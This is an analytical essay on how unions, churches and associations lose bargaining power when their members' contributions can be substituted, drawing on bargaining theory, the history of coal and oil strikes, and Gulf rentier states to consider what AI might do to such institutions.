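# How churches, unions and associations lose bargaining power when AI replaces human labour and participation

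## What churches, unions and associations bargain with

A civil-society institution is an organisation between the household and the state that people join or support, such as a church, union, club or charity. Writers disagree about what civil society includes, and some count the family, but most exclude government and business.

Churches, unions and associations have often won concessions from employers and governments that had far more money and force. Unions obtained higher wages and shorter hours, and veterans' associations obtained pensions. They succeeded partly through persuasion and law, and partly through bargaining power, which is the ability to obtain concessions because refusing them would harm the other side. Employers needed people to dig coal and connect telephone calls, and governments needed people to pay taxes and serve in armies. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the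 question of what happens to that power when machines can supply what members supplied.

Members can withhold many things, and a collective refusal of any of them is a withdrawal. Workers can stop working. Citizens can refuse to pay taxes or do military service, or they can vote for someone else. Believers and donors can withhold their money and the unpaid work that schools, hospitals and relief programmes often rely on. Officials and ordinary subjects can stop obeying, and clergy can deny a government their public approval.

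Gene Sharp, an American scholar of nonviolent resistance, built a theory of politics on such refusals. His *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990) traces the power of rulers to six sources: authority, the number of people who cooperate, their skills, their habits of obedience and shared beliefs, material resources, and the means of punishment. Rulers produce none of these alone. Even the police who punish the disobedient could refuse. In *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, Brian Martin called this the "consent theory of power".

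The sociologist Frances Fox Piven reached a similar view from studying American protest. In a presidential address printed in the American Sociological Review (2008), she asked why people without wealth, office or weapons ever win anything. Her answer was "interdependent power", the potential power that anyone who contributes to a system of cooperation has over the others who depend on it. Tenants have some power over landlords because fields lie idle without labour, and parishioners have some over priests. One contribution can also protect another. The vote makes strikes more effective because a government that fears voters is slower to send troops against strikers. The American strikes of the 1930s won unions a legal framework, and on Piven's account the unions' influence in elections helped preserve it in later decades.

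### Need, organisation and independence

Members' contributions give an institution influence only if the other side wants them, the members can withdraw them collectively, and the institution does not depend on the other side for money or permission.

An organisation can bargain by withholding something only if the other side actually wants it. A government loses nothing when a chess club stops playing chess, however united the club's members are. Sharp wrote of the rulers' "relative need" for what their subjects provide, and this need can fall even when an organisation's members have not changed.

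Collective withdrawal takes organisation. Sharp observed that rulers can deal with subjects one at a time when those subjects have no organisations of their own. Piven thought that interdependent power usually stays latent for similar reasons. To use it, people must recognise that others depend on them, which is hard when the prevailing account of the economy emphasises what investors contribute and leaves out cleaners. They must also act together, usually break rules that exist to keep them cooperating, and survive the interruption, since they depend on the same arrangement. She also listed the church among the ties that can hold people back from protest.

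An organisation's independence depends partly on who controls its income. If the state pays the clergy or the employer collects the union's dues, the income can stop on the day a dispute begins. Independence depends just as much on whether members need the other side's permission to use what they work with. *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (2026), a paper on digital technology and union busting, describes a strike of graduate instructors at Boston University in which some strikers lost access to their own course sites and to the system for submitting grades. Instructors who keep everything on the university's software leave much of a course behind when they walk out, while those who keep their notes on paper can take most of it with them.

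A union can keep its members, its strike fund and its legal right to strike, and still lose influence because the employer no longer needs the members' work.

### A simple bargaining model

Economists describe this with a small piece of algebra. Suppose that cooperation between an employer and a union's members is worth V in total. Without the members the employer gets V0, perhaps from machines, stockpiles or replacement staff. Without the employer the members get u, from strike pay or other jobs. A deal creates a gain of V − V0 − u over what the two sides would have had apart. If the members' share of that gain is b, a number between 0 and 1, they receive

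u + b(V − V0 − u).

*Labor Economics B* (Kudoh, 2025), a set of university lecture notes, presents the same rule as a version of the Nash solution, a standard formula for dividing a gain between two parties. In this example, V is 100, u is 10 and b is 0.5, and only the employer's fallback changes.

| Employer's fallback, V0 | Gain from a deal | Members receive | Employer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
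| 20 | 70 | 45 | 55 |
| 80 | 10 | 15 | 85 |
| 95 | −5 | no deal (10 elsewhere) | 95 |

The members in the middle row produce the same 100 as those in the top row, but they receive a third as much because the employer can now do nearly as well without them. Each unit added to V0 reduces what the members receive by b units, until V0 reaches 90 and there is no gain left to divide. Above 90, the two sides are better off apart and have nothing to bargain over.

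The share b stands for everything else that makes one side a tougher negotiator. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, put patience first. A union with a large strike fund can afford to wait, as can a firm with a warehouse full of finished goods. Commitment also helps. Union leaders who have roused their members to insist on a certain wage can credibly tell management that they cannot accept less. This tactic works best for negotiators who answer to a constituency, so a body with real members has an advantage over a lone petitioner.

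The kind of substitute the employer has also matters. Muthoo distinguished an inside option, which a party enjoys while the dispute lasts, from an outside option, which it takes by walking away for good. An inside option shifts the settlement whatever its value, as V0 does in the table. An outside option has no effect unless it is worth more than the party would get anyway. Suppose a stoppage leaves the employer with nothing, so that the formula gives the members 55 and the employer 45. Threatening to bring in a permanent replacement worth 20 then has no effect, because the employer would rather have 45. If the replacement is worth 80, the members must settle for 20. So a mediocre machine can hurt a union at once if it keeps a service going through a strike. If it is offered only as a permanent replacement, it may change nothing for years and then, after a modest improvement, change the terms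 greatly.

Technology can also raise V, the value of joint work. If new software raises V from 100 to 200 and the fallback, V0, from 20 to 80, the members receive 65 instead of 45. They lose only when V0 rises by more than V.

The model is crude. It treats a church's blessing or a regiment's loyalty as if either could be bought, and it leaves out anger and principle. It also predicts that strikes should never happen when both sides are fully informed, since each could foresee the settlement and agree to it without a fight. But it isolates the quantity that the argument about AI depends on, which is what the other side can still get when members refuse.

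### The bottleneck exception

The fallback, V0, is lower than the share of tasks that machines perform wherever the remaining tasks are a bottleneck, a step that the rest of production depends on. If machines do 95 per cent of the work but nothing ships without the last 5 per cent, a stoppage by the people who do that 5 per cent halts all output, so V0 is 0 rather than 95.

The few workers who remain do surprisingly well under the formula. If one worker in twenty keeps a job, the combined amount the remaining workers could earn elsewhere falls from 10 to 0.5. The formula gives them 50.25, more than the whole workforce received when V0 was 20. Piven made a similar point about domestic workers in an interview with Global Dialogue, the magazine of the International Sociological Association, saying that if maids and nannies stay at home, the lawyers and managers who employ them may not get to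 work either.

Economists describe such cases with an "O-ring" model, in which the qualities of the separate tasks multiply, so one failure spoils the product however good the rest is. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation* (2026), applied this model to workers with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. Partial automation can raise labour income because the tasks left to people become more valuable.

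A bottleneck gives workers power only while it lasts, so a group can be at its strongest shortly before its employer stops needing it. That power also belongs only to the workers who hold the bottleneck. The nineteen workers who left gain nothing from the twentieth's strong position unless the union makes him share the gains. Five specialists are also easier to replace or buy off than a hundred. Joshua Gans warns in *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026) that automating one task changes the return to automating the next, so firms may adopt a whole package of tools at once, and that the effect on wages becomes less predictable once full automation is credible.

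### Four routes to a weaker institution

A substitute is whatever lets an employer or state do without the contribution that members withdraw. Most plainly, it weakens an institution by reducing what the employer or state loses when members withdraw, which is a rise in V0. In Leduc and Liu's (2024) model of the business cycle, where firms may choose to automate, the threat of automation alone weakens workers in wage negotiations. An institution's success can also attract substitutes. Economists use the word rent for pay above what a worker could get elsewhere, and Acemoglu and Restrepo (2023), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, showed in theory that employers aim automation at jobs where such rents are high. They found American data from 1980 to 2016 consistent with this.

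Evidence from strikes will tend to understate how much AI weakens unions' bargaining power. During the graduate students' strike at Boston University, administrators suggested in an email that instructors might use generative AI to give feedback on assignments or run discussions. After an outcry, the university denied any plan to replace strikers with AI, and *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* reports no sign that it did so. But universities have unusual reasons to keep their graduate students. Most employers who could replace workers with AI would probably do so well before a strike, so studies of strikes would miss those cases.

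States can also come to need their people less. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviewed explanations for the rise of democracy, several of which hold that rulers widened the franchise when they needed mass armies, taxes for war and educated workers. Automated weapons and automated work would reduce those needs, much as oil revenue does in a rentier state, which lives largely on rents from abroad and taxes its people little. Von Knebel qualified this account, noting that the returns from schooling took decades and were spread so widely that no single industrialist had much reason to pay for it. He also did not expect drones to replace the whole military workforce in the near term. A state's reduced need for people harms a church or a veterans' league mostly indirectly, because a minister has less reason to receive its delegation when its members count for less as taxpayers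 and recruits.

Crowding out, the loss of an institution's role when someone else provides the same service, weakens the institution by drawing away its members. People join a parish, a lodge or a union partly for benefits such as meals, sick pay, legal advice and company in old age. If a welfare office or a business offers the same thing more cheaply, some of them stop coming. As the institution loses members, it also loses the means to organise a refusal, even if nobody has defeated it in a dispute and the government meant only to help the poor.

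Finally, AI can weaken these groups by imitating their members' participation. A handwritten letter to a legislator or a day's march is a costly signal, an act that shows real commitment because it is hard to fake. Muthoo illustrates the logic with the sale of a house. A seller who calls her house a good one convinces nobody, because the seller of a bad house would say the same. Strikes and other costly delays do convey information, since only a party that means what it says will bear the losses. Once a machine can write ten thousand different letters for a few dollars, a legislator has reason to doubt every letter, including those that real constituents spent an evening writing.

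Earlier substitutes mostly worked along one of these routes. Oil could replace coal in a power station, but it could not offer counsel or write a petition. AI could work along all four at once, because the same general-purpose system can do office work, offer counsel and company, and write a petition, while the profits from it give the state something to tax other than wages. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make this breadth central to their hypothesis that people could lose influence over the economy, state and culture step by step as AI replaces them there. They expect unions to lose leverage where employers have AI alternatives, governments to depend less on citizens' taxes and service, and protests and public consultations to count for less. They also expect people to turn to AI for mentoring, therapy and friendship, even where it is worse than a human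 being, because it is patient and always available. These arguments concern capable systems in wide use, and they apply unevenly to what members supply. They apply more to drafting a sermon, which software can do in seconds, than to a bishop's blessing, which a government can still get only from the bishop.

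## Coal miners and the switch to oil

For several decades, coal miners had more bargaining power than almost any other workers. In his article *Carbon democracy* (2009), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argued that this power came largely from how coal was transported, and that miners lost much of it when industrial countries turned to oil.

Before coal, he argues, wood, crops, wind and running water supplied energy from a wide area, so no group of workers could cut it off. Most high-quality coal, by contrast, came from a few districts, such as South Wales, the Ruhr and Appalachia, and travelled to factories, ports and power stations along a small number of railways and canals. Many people worked at the junctions of these routes. If miners, railwaymen or dockers stopped work, everything that ran on steam or electricity soon stopped too.

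Miners were also unusually willing to strike. In the older method of mining, two men worked a section of the seam together and decided where to cut and how much coal to leave to hold up the roof. Supervisors rarely saw them. In many strikes, miners defended this independence against machinery, longer hours or more dangerous work. Mitchell gives the following American strike rates per 1,000 employees.

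| Period | Coal mining | All industries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1881–86 | 134 | 72 | 1.9 |
| 1887–93 | 241 | 73.3 | 3.3 |
| 1894–1900 | 215 | 66.4 | 3.2 |
| 1901–05 | 208 | 86.9 | 2.4 |

(The article gives the second period as 1887–99, which is apparently a misprint because the next one starts in 1894.) Mitchell puts the overall rate at about three times the average, which fits the middle of the period better than its ends. Coal strikes also lasted much longer than other strikes.

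Mitchell uses European examples to show what miners gained by striking, which strike rates don't measure. Coal strikes in Germany in early 1889 and that December shocked the new Kaiser, Wilhelm II, into abandoning Bismarck's hard line and supporting labour reforms. In March 1890 the Kaiser convened an international conference in Berlin, which called for common standards for work in coal mines and for limits on the employment of women and children. On the day it opened, 260,000 miners in England and Wales began a strike that the New York Times described as by far the biggest in the history of organised labour.

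### From strikes to votes and welfare

Mitchell argues that this power helped win the vote and the welfare state. He relies partly on the career of Mackenzie King, a former Canadian labour minister who had helped settle more than forty strikes. In 1914 the massacre of striking miners at Ludlow, Colorado, caused a political crisis for the Rockefeller family, which owned the mines. The family hired King to find a better way of managing workers. King warned in 1918 that a sudden stoppage of coal mines and railways would paralyse a nation more effectively than a wartime blockade. He later served as Canada's prime minister for twenty-two years and designed much of its welfare state. Mitchell concludes that fear of such stoppages helped push industrialists and their political allies to accept welfare programmes and universal suffrage, which they expected to weaken working-class mobilisation.

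King's career is good evidence that one founder of a welfare state had coal and railway strikes in mind. The evidence linking strikes to the vote is thinner. Most men and women in Europe gained the vote only in the twentieth century, decades after the strikes of 1889–90, and governments' need for mass armies would explain much of the timing. Mitchell does not systematically compare countries that depended on coal with countries that did not, though he observes that coal strikes in Ottoman Anatolia and at Port Said in Egypt had less political force because little local industry relied on the coal. In a later podcast interview, the Research Institute for Sustainability's *If there's a problem of oil and democracy, we're part of it*, he called the ability to shut down a country's energy system the source of mass democracy. His article claims only that this ability helped, which is easier to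 defend.

### Why oil was harder to stop

Underground pressure drives oil to the surface, so an oilfield needs fewer workers than a coalfield for the same amount of energy. Oil workers are also above ground, where managers can watch them. Pumps and pipelines do much of the work that railwaymen did for coal, and a ship that burns oil needs no stokers. In 1946 a Lebanese official complained that two million tons of oil flowed through the port of Tripoli a year, while one cotton mill in the town employed four times as many people as the oil terminal and refinery together.

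Oil also crosses oceans easily. From the 1920s, producers exported some 60 to 80 per cent of it, while the share of coal that crossed a border settled at about 15 per cent. Tankers often left port without a final destination and were given one on the way, so a company could respond to a strike at one oilfield by sending ships from another. Mitchell likens the coal network to a tree, with a single trunk and branches at each end, and the oil network to an electrical grid, in which the flow can switch to another path. In the bargaining model, a local oil strike left the customer with a good fallback. Companies could also register their ships abroad, under "flags of convenience", which let them escape the labour laws that workers had won through earlier strikes.

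Oil still had bottlenecks. Mitchell describes how, during an uprising in Iraq in 1948, oil workers shut down K3, a pumping station that supplied fuel to the other stations on the pipeline. They posted guards to stop any gasoline from leaving. After two weeks the company surrounded the site with machine guns and armoured cars and cut off the food supply. The strikers set out to march 250 kilometres to Baghdad, but the police trapped them at Fallujah and sent their leaders to prison.

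These workers had found a point as critical as any railway junction, but armed force defeated them. The geographer Mazen Labban, reviewing Mitchell's book for the journal Antipode, similarly objected that Mitchell treats oil networks as hard for workers to disrupt, yet shows companies and governments restricting the flow of oil very effectively. Labban inferred that the workers' weakness must come partly from something other than the physical properties of oil. The history of oil strikes supports him. The Saudi authorities jailed or deported the leaders of strikes against the oil company Aramco, whereas Iran's oil workers later helped to bring down a government. Fewer workers and flexible shipping made oil strikes harder to win, but the result also depended on who controlled the police and the army.

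### The Marshall Plan and Europe's miners

Mitchell also claims that American officials promoted oil in Europe partly to defeat its miners. After the Second World War, miners again formed the core of a militant labour movement there. Western Europe had almost no oil, so the United States sent scarce steel to the Persian Gulf for a pipeline from eastern Saudi Arabia to the Mediterranean. According to Mitchell, officials justified this use of steel and Marshall Plan money partly by "the need to undermine the political power of Europe's coal-miners". He cites the diaries of James Forrestal, the American defence secretary, and an article by the historian David Painter.

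*Oil for Containment* (2009), the Wilson Quarterly's summary of a later article by Painter, puts Marshall Plan spending on oil at about $1.2 billion, more than a tenth of all the aid. Saudi oil output roughly tripled in four years, and by 1950 the Middle East supplied 85 per cent of Europe's oil imports.

Historians of the programme emphasise other motives. The abstract of Painter's *Oil and the Marshall Plan* (1984), which Mitchell cites, presents the main difficulty as balancing Europe's recovery against the interests of American oil companies. Painter's later article, as The Wilson Quarterly summarises it, stresses Europe's dollar shortage, which American leaders feared would increase support for communist parties and push Western Europe towards Soviet oil. *Creating the Conditions for Western European Petroculture* (Groß, Melsted and Chachereau, 2023) describes a programme meant to connect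 Europe's infrastructure, expand key industries and contain communism through economic growth.

Fighting communism and weakening miners were overlapping aims, since communists led the largest miners' union in France. Some officials may well have welcomed oil for both reasons, but weakening miners looks like one of several motives, and probably not the main one. The new oil also could not have broken the miners' power quickly, because coal supplied 85 per cent of the energy used in the Marshall Plan countries in 1948 and oil remained a distant second for more than a decade.

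### Did oil replace coal at all?

The French historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz rejects the premise that oil replaced coal. In *Climate, The Left, and History* (2024), he argues that oil did not circumvent the miners, because it mainly powered cars, and making cars consumed enormous quantities of coal. He attributes the fall in miners' numbers to better mining technology. He develops his case against Mitchell in *More and More and More*, which Dunlap (2025) summarises in a review. Fressoz objects that Mitchell compares coal and oil at different moments in their histories and neglects the international coal trade, which was still larger than the oil trade in the 1950s. He also accuses Mitchell of projecting the British government's 1984 campaign against the miners onto earlier decades. He writes that the miners lost to "the army, redundancies and foreign coal".

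Fressoz is right that coal did not disappear worldwide. Pirani (2025) notes in another review of the book that China now burns about fifteen times as much coal as Britain did at its nineteenth-century peak. But a union bargains with particular customers, and rising coal use in China does not help a miner in Yorkshire. In Britain, oil and gas did take markets from coal. According to *Keeping the Lights On*, an essay in the journal Mediations on energy and coal strikes, coal's share of the energy used in Britain fell from 85.4 per cent in 1955 to 46.6 per cent in 1970, as cheap oil replaced it in heavy industry, diesel engines replaced steam on the railways and North Sea gas took over other uses.

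The same essay supports Fressoz on machinery. Machines that cut and loaded coal in a single operation handled 23 per cent of British output in 1957 and 92 per cent by 1968. The number of collieries fell from 698 in 1955 to 292 in 1971. British miners therefore faced substitutes for both their coal and their labour at the same time. Foreign coal is also a substitute, so Fressoz's account largely keeps substitution as part of the explanation but changes which substitute mattered.

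Britain's miners lost badly in 1926, when the country still ran almost entirely on coal, which is harder to reconcile with Mitchell's argument. Their control of the coal supply was not enough without allies who would keep striking. Other unions joined them in a general strike but called it off after nine days, and the miners fought on alone until hunger drove them back to work.

### Ideas, parties and organisation

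Labban objects more broadly that Mitchell leaves out workers' thinking and organisations. Mitchell's book argues that coal itself connected workers more than class culture, ideology or political organisation did. Labban replies that mass-circulation newspapers and political parties also connected them, by spreading ideas and building a common cause. He cites Rosa Luxemburg, the Marxist writer who analysed the Russian strikes of 1905. She thought a mass strike mattered largely because it educated the people who took part. They would keep the political understanding they had gained even if their employer took back a wage rise.

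Smith-Nonini and Nonini, in *Fueling the Neoliberal Turn* (2014), admire the book but make a similar criticism. They point to other ways labour shaped democracy, including through the socialists who governed some American cities in the early twentieth century and the labour movements of post-war Europe, neither of which relied mainly on stopping coal.

Mitchell's point about position survives these objections, since even a well-read and united union of clockmakers could not have shut down Berlin. But the objections do show that position explains only what a group could do, and that parties, newspapers and unions help explain whether it acted and whether others joined in. Mitchell partly accepts this, writing that the miners' power derived "not just from the organizations they formed" but also from the coal they could cut off. His critics are right, though, that he says far more about the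 coal than about the organizations.

### Britain's miners win, 1972 and 1974

Britain's National Union of Mineworkers (NUM) offers a useful test of whether a fuel's share of the energy supply determines its miners' power, because the same union fought the state three times in thirteen years and won twice. In 1972 it won in seven weeks, although coal had already lost nearly half of its share.

The miners still had leverage because many power stations burned coal. Oil had replaced coal in boilers and locomotives, but electricity had spread through the rest of the economy. In 1972, during the first national coal strike in nearly fifty years, the miners picketed power stations and the docks that could supply them. Arthur Scargill, then a rising militant and later the union's president, recalled bringing a thousand pickets to Ipswich dock in an hour and a half, closing it within an hour and then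 moving on to the power stations. By his account, they shut down all of East Anglia in two days. Edward Heath's Conservative government gave in on pay.

The miners prepared the next dispute more carefully. In late 1973 they began to work to rule, which ran down the country's coal stocks before any strike. Arab oil producers had just cut their supplies, so oil, the government's main alternative to coal, was also scarce and expensive. Heath limited most businesses to three consecutive days of electricity a week. In February 1974, with the miners on strike, he held an election on the question "Who governs Britain?" and lost. The incoming Labour government settled with the miners and adopted a plan to expand the coal industry.

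### Britain's miners lose, 1984–85

Conservatives studied these defeats, and in 1977 a group under the MP Nicholas Ridley drew up a plan for the next confrontation. The Economist published its main points in 1978. Nearly all of them were responses to something the miners had done in 1972 or 1974. According to *Keeping the Lights On*, the plan recommended building the largest possible coal stocks, especially at power stations, and preparing to import coal. It also recommended that haulage firms recruit non-union drivers, that power stations be able to burn either coal or oil, and that the state cut off money to strikers and train a large mobile police force to deal with pickets.

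Margaret Thatcher's government had about five years to prepare for a miners' strike before the coal board announced the closure of twenty pits in March 1984. By then Britain had roughly 50 million tonnes of coal in stock, more than half of what its power stations burned in a year. The strike also began as winter ended and demand for electricity fell, whereas the earlier strikes had started in January and February.

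Burning more oil then made the coal stocks last longer. British power stations burned about a third less coal in 1984 than in 1983, and extra oil made up most of the difference. In Muthoo's terms, the extra oil was an inside option. It was very expensive, and the stations went back to coal when the strike ended, so oil helped to defeat the miners without permanently replacing their coal. Smith-Nonini and Nonini credit the defeat to the discovery of North Sea oil. That discovery certainly made the extra fuel easier to afford, but the oil would have helped less without the stockpile.

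The miners were also divided. The NUM's leaders held no national ballot and relied on each coalfield to join. About 27,000 Nottinghamshire miners voted in their own ballot, and nearly three-quarters opposed a strike. Most kept working throughout the strike. They worked in relatively productive pits and had less reason to fear closure. Their coal mattered because part of the national stockpile lay at striking pits, where pickets and sympathetic railwaymen could stop it from moving.

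A small group, the pit deputies, might still have changed the result. They were the supervisors responsible for safety, and the law required them to be present whenever men worked underground. In September 1984 their union voted by more than four to one to strike, which would have closed the Nottinghamshire pits as well. The coal board settled with the deputies in October, and the working pits stayed open.

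The law had also changed since 1972, when miners could picket docks and power stations where none of them worked. The Employment Act 1980 largely confined lawful picketing to a striker's own workplace, and the Employment Act 1982 allowed employers to sue unions for damages. The coal board made little use of either act. The most damaging case came from within the divided union, when two Yorkshire miners sued the NUM for calling the strike official without a ballot. When the union defied the ruling, the High Court fined it £200,000 and then ordered the seizure of its funds.

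The miners returned to work in March 1985, after almost a year, without an agreement. Substitution explains why the government could hold out for so long. With stocks as low as in early 1974, it would probably have had to settle within weeks, however much its ministers disliked the union. But the physical properties of coal and oil had not changed since 1974, and Britain's long shift from coal to oil had partly reversed after the oil crisis. Politicians had deliberately created three new factors: a stockpile, a willingness to pay for oil and a prepared police force. The fourth was a split in the union, which probably decided how the strike ended. If the union had been united and the deputies had joined it, the government would have had to rely on its reserves through a second winter.

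Defeat also removed the miners' say over machinery. Before the strike, the NUM had resisted MINOS, a computer system that let managers on the surface monitor and control work underground, because its members expected it to eliminate jobs and end their independence. In 1983 the union's conference approved a draft agreement that would have kept existing arrangements in place until both sides agreed on any new technology. After 1985 the coal board installed the system widely. Face workers later told interviewers that managers could watch them all the time and slow their machines from the surface. Men still worked at the coalface, however. *Keeping the Lights On* quotes a British automation engineer who said that the technology to remove them existed and that some Australian coalfaces already ran without anyone on them. He attributed the difference to Australia's "different union system and union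 agreements".

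## Merchants, workers and associations in the Gulf oil states

Margaret Thatcher's government still had to tax the public and win elections while it fought the miners. The Persian Gulf monarchs came to need much less from their people, because most of their income came from selling oil abroad. In 2018 oil and gas still provided at least 70 per cent of government revenue in five of the six Gulf monarchies.

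These monarchies are the best-known rentier states. Early twentieth-century economists used the term for European states that lent money abroad. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, credits the modern meaning to Hussein Mahdavy, who in a 1970 study of Iran applied it to any state that receives substantial rents from "foreign individuals, concerns or governments". In 1987 Hazem Beblawi narrowed the definition to states where foreigners pay the rent, the government receives it directly, and only a few people produce it while everyone else distributes or spends it. Most crop-exporting states don't meet this definition, because farming employs many people and the money goes first to private sellers.

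Each condition in Beblawi's definition removes something that people could otherwise withhold. If foreigners pay the rent, citizens have few taxes to refuse, and merchants cannot withhold revenue they never receive. If few people produce the rent, few can stop it by striking. This is also why some forecasters compare income from AI with income from oil.

### Kuwait's merchants

Before oil, Kuwait's economy depended on pearling and long-distance trade. The ruling Al Sabah family relied on duties paid by merchants, who owned the boats and could leave. Around 1910 Sheikh Mubarak raised taxes, and several leading pearl merchants moved to Bahrain. He cancelled the taxes and asked them to come back.

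In 1938 the leading merchant families elected a fourteen-member council, which took over the country's finances. By then an oil company was paying the ruler for its concession, and the council demanded that he hand over the payments. He dissolved the council after about six months.

Kuwait began exporting oil in 1946. The ruler soon no longer needed the duties that merchants paid, and the merchants came to depend on his spending. The government bought their land at inflated prices, gave them contracts and protected them from foreign competitors. In the conclusion to her book on Kuwait and Qatar, Crystal (1990) called this "a trade of power for wealth", in which the merchants gave up formal political influence and the rulers guaranteed their economic survival.

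A ruler with such a good fallback had little need to pay the merchants anything. He probably paid them to avoid conflict with the one group that had shown it could organise against him. The merchants also kept their own chamber of commerce, founded in 1959, and regained some say over economic policy when oil revenue fell in the 1980s and 1990s. The same fall had different effects in Qatar and Bahrain, so a ruler's need for money does not by itself restore the influence of business.

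Gulf rulers also came to rely on the United States and Britain for military protection that domestic groups had once provided, according to MERIP's *Oil Gas and the Future of Arab Gulf Countries* (1997). Religious scholars, tribal leaders and merchants kept a place in the political order partly because they could still "deliver" popular support, which no foreign ally could supply.

Foreign troops can also protect a ruler from his own subjects. During mass protests in Bahrain in 2011, the country's trade union federation called general strikes. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent forces to support the monarchy, and employers dismissed several thousand workers.

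### The Aramco strikes

Saudi Arabia's oil workers seemed better placed than the merchants, since the king's income depended on their work. In the mid-1950s Aramco, then American-owned, employed about 14,000 Saudis and brought the treasury about $200 million a year, or roughly $14,000 for each Saudi worker.

These workers had struck successfully before. According to the encyclopedia article *1953 Aramco Saudi Arabia strike*, 137 Arab drillers stopped work in July 1945 because Americans and other foreigners earned more. About 1,700 Italian employees joined them, and within four weeks all 9,000 Arab workers were on strike. Aramco negotiated with a workers' committee to end it.

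TIME's 1953 report *Saudi Arabia* described that year's dispute at Aramco as the country's first real labour disturbance. It began when nine employees demanded "justice" for all 15,000 Saudi workers. The king had never made a law for or against strikes. In October the government arrested the workers' leaders, and nearly the whole Saudi workforce walked out. An Aramco manager later complained to TIME that the leaders had wanted not only raises but also the cost-of-living allowances that Americans received. Robert Vitalis's *America's Kingdom*, the best-known history of these disputes, traces the company's unequal treatment of workers to the segregated mining camps of the American West. A few years after the strike, TIME counted only nineteen Saudis living among the Americans in the senior staff camp.

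The government broke the 1953 strike with troops, but Aramco raised pay afterwards. A second strike followed in June 1956. King Saud banned strikes by decree, and the police arrested the organisers.

The second strike seems to have posed little threat to the king's income. Aramco reported that output averaged more than a million barrels a day in each of the first ten months of 1956, including June, then fell by about 32 per cent in November and December, when the Suez crisis disrupted shipping. Monthly averages could hide a stoppage of a few days, but the closure of the Suez Canal plainly reduced output far more than the strike did.

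The crackdown also destroyed the associations around the strikers. *Migration, Minorities, and Radical Networks* (Matthiesen, 2014) describes a secret society that Shia intellectuals founded in the port of Qatif in 1948–49. Its public front was a committee to help poor students, which ran a library, an evening school and a theatre. Many Shia, a minority that faced official discrimination, joined the left because it promised to include them. After the strikes the activists went underground or into exile. Membership of a banned group could bring a long prison sentence and occasionally death, so people burnt their papers. An amnesty in 1975 came with the understanding that nobody would talk about the movement's history.

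### Workers whom the state can deport

The Saudi government could also deport foreign workers. On 27 February 1949 Pakistani employees at Dhahran wrote to tell an Aramco vice-president that they had formed an organisation. A British government file, Qatar Digital Library's *Deportation of Pakistani employees from Aramco* (1949), opens ten days later. The dates alone do not prove that the letter caused the deportations, but foreign workers who organised clearly risked being deported.

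In the 1940s and 1950s foreigners had strengthened the labour movement. Matthiesen shows that Palestinian, Lebanese, Syrian and other employees brought experience of political parties and strikes, while teachers at the company's schools passed banned magazines to their students. A campaigner's memoir, DAWN's *Hard Lessons From Decades Advocating for Human Rights in Saudi Arabia*, however, calls the mass strike "homegrown". Both can be right, since Saudis may have learned how to organise from foreign colleagues but had grievances of their own.

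Gulf employers later recruited many more workers from South and South-East Asia, whom governments considered politically safer than Arabs from other countries. Under the *kafala* (sponsorship) system, a migrant's right to live in the country depended on one employer. Migrants who went on strike could therefore lose their homes and residence permits as well as their jobs. By 2018 the six monarchies had about 29 million foreign residents and 27 million citizens. Private employers depended on foreign workers, who had no vote. Citizens had some political standing, but most of those with jobs in Kuwait and Qatar worked for the state and relied on it for their pay.

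Migrants have won concessions when others could press their case. In 2014 trade unionists from other countries brought a complaint against Qatar at the International Labour Organization, the United Nations labour agency, as Qatar prepared to host the 2022 football World Cup. The government agreed to reforms in 2017, and it later introduced a minimum wage and let most workers change jobs without their employer's permission. Qatar could easily replace individual workers, but damage to its reputation would have been harder to repair before the tournament. Enforcement remained patchy, and migrants still could not form unions.

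### How oil might weaken independent groups

Ross used case studies of the Middle East to distinguish several ways oil might keep a country undemocratic. Three of them make up what he called the rentier effect. One is the *taxation effect*, in which a government with oil revenue taxes people lightly and they demand less of a say in return. Another is the *spending effect*, in which the government pays for jobs, subsidies and favours that reduce discontent.

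The third, the *group-formation effect*, is the most directly relevant to civil-society institutions. A government with enough oil money uses it to prevent independent social groups from forming. One version of the argument concerns business owners, whose independence from the crown supposedly helped bring democracy to England and France. Another concerns clubs, unions and other associations where people learn to cooperate.

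Scholars disagree about whether governments weaken independent business and institutions on purpose. Ruth First, writing about Libya, found no consistent policy against an independent business class, although state enterprises left it little room to grow. Kiren Chaudhry argued that in the 1970s Middle Eastern governments deliberately destroyed independent institutions and built others that served the state. The difference matters little to a merchant who has lost his market, but an association would find it harder to survive a deliberate policy.

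Ross added two other explanations to the rentier effect. Oil revenue may pay for soldiers and police, which he called the *repression effect*, or it may make a country rich without the social changes that usually accompany wealth, which he called the *modernisation effect*. Ronald Inglehart, a scholar of social values, had argued that industrial and service jobs give workers specialised skills that improve their bargaining power against elites. An economy that grows by pumping oil creates fewer such jobs.

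John Waterbury, a political scientist who studied the Middle East, disputed the taxation effect. He found little evidence that taxes there had ever produced demands for accountable government. Heavy taxes had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but the rebels did not ask for parliaments. Kuwait's merchants are a partial exception, since they asked for both lower taxes and a council.

### Ross's test

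Ross tested these ideas on data from 113 states between 1971 and 1997. The data gave him 2,183 country-years, each of which is one country observed in one year. His basic equation was

Regime(t) = a + b₁Oil(t−5) + b₂Minerals(t−5) + b₃log Income(t−5) + b₄Islam + b₅OECD + b₆Regime(t−5) + year effects.

*Regime* is a score from 0 for a complete autocracy to 10 for a full democracy. *Oil* is the value of fuel exports as a percentage of national output, and *Minerals* is the same for other ores and metals. *Islam* is the Muslim share of the population, and *OECD* marks the rich industrial democracies. Because the equation includes a country's score five years earlier, it measures how far oil predicts the change since then. The delay also makes it less likely that the political system caused the oil exports.

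The estimate for b₁ was −0.0346, so a country whose oil exports equalled about 45 per cent of its output, as Kuwait's did, would score about 1.5 points lower after five years than a similar country without oil. Other minerals had a slightly larger effect per percentage point of output. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect, as rentier theory predicts.

Poor countries lost the most. In the model, a country of twenty million people loses 0.93 points from a new field worth $10 billion a year if its income is $800 per person, but only 0.16 points if its income is $8,000 per person.

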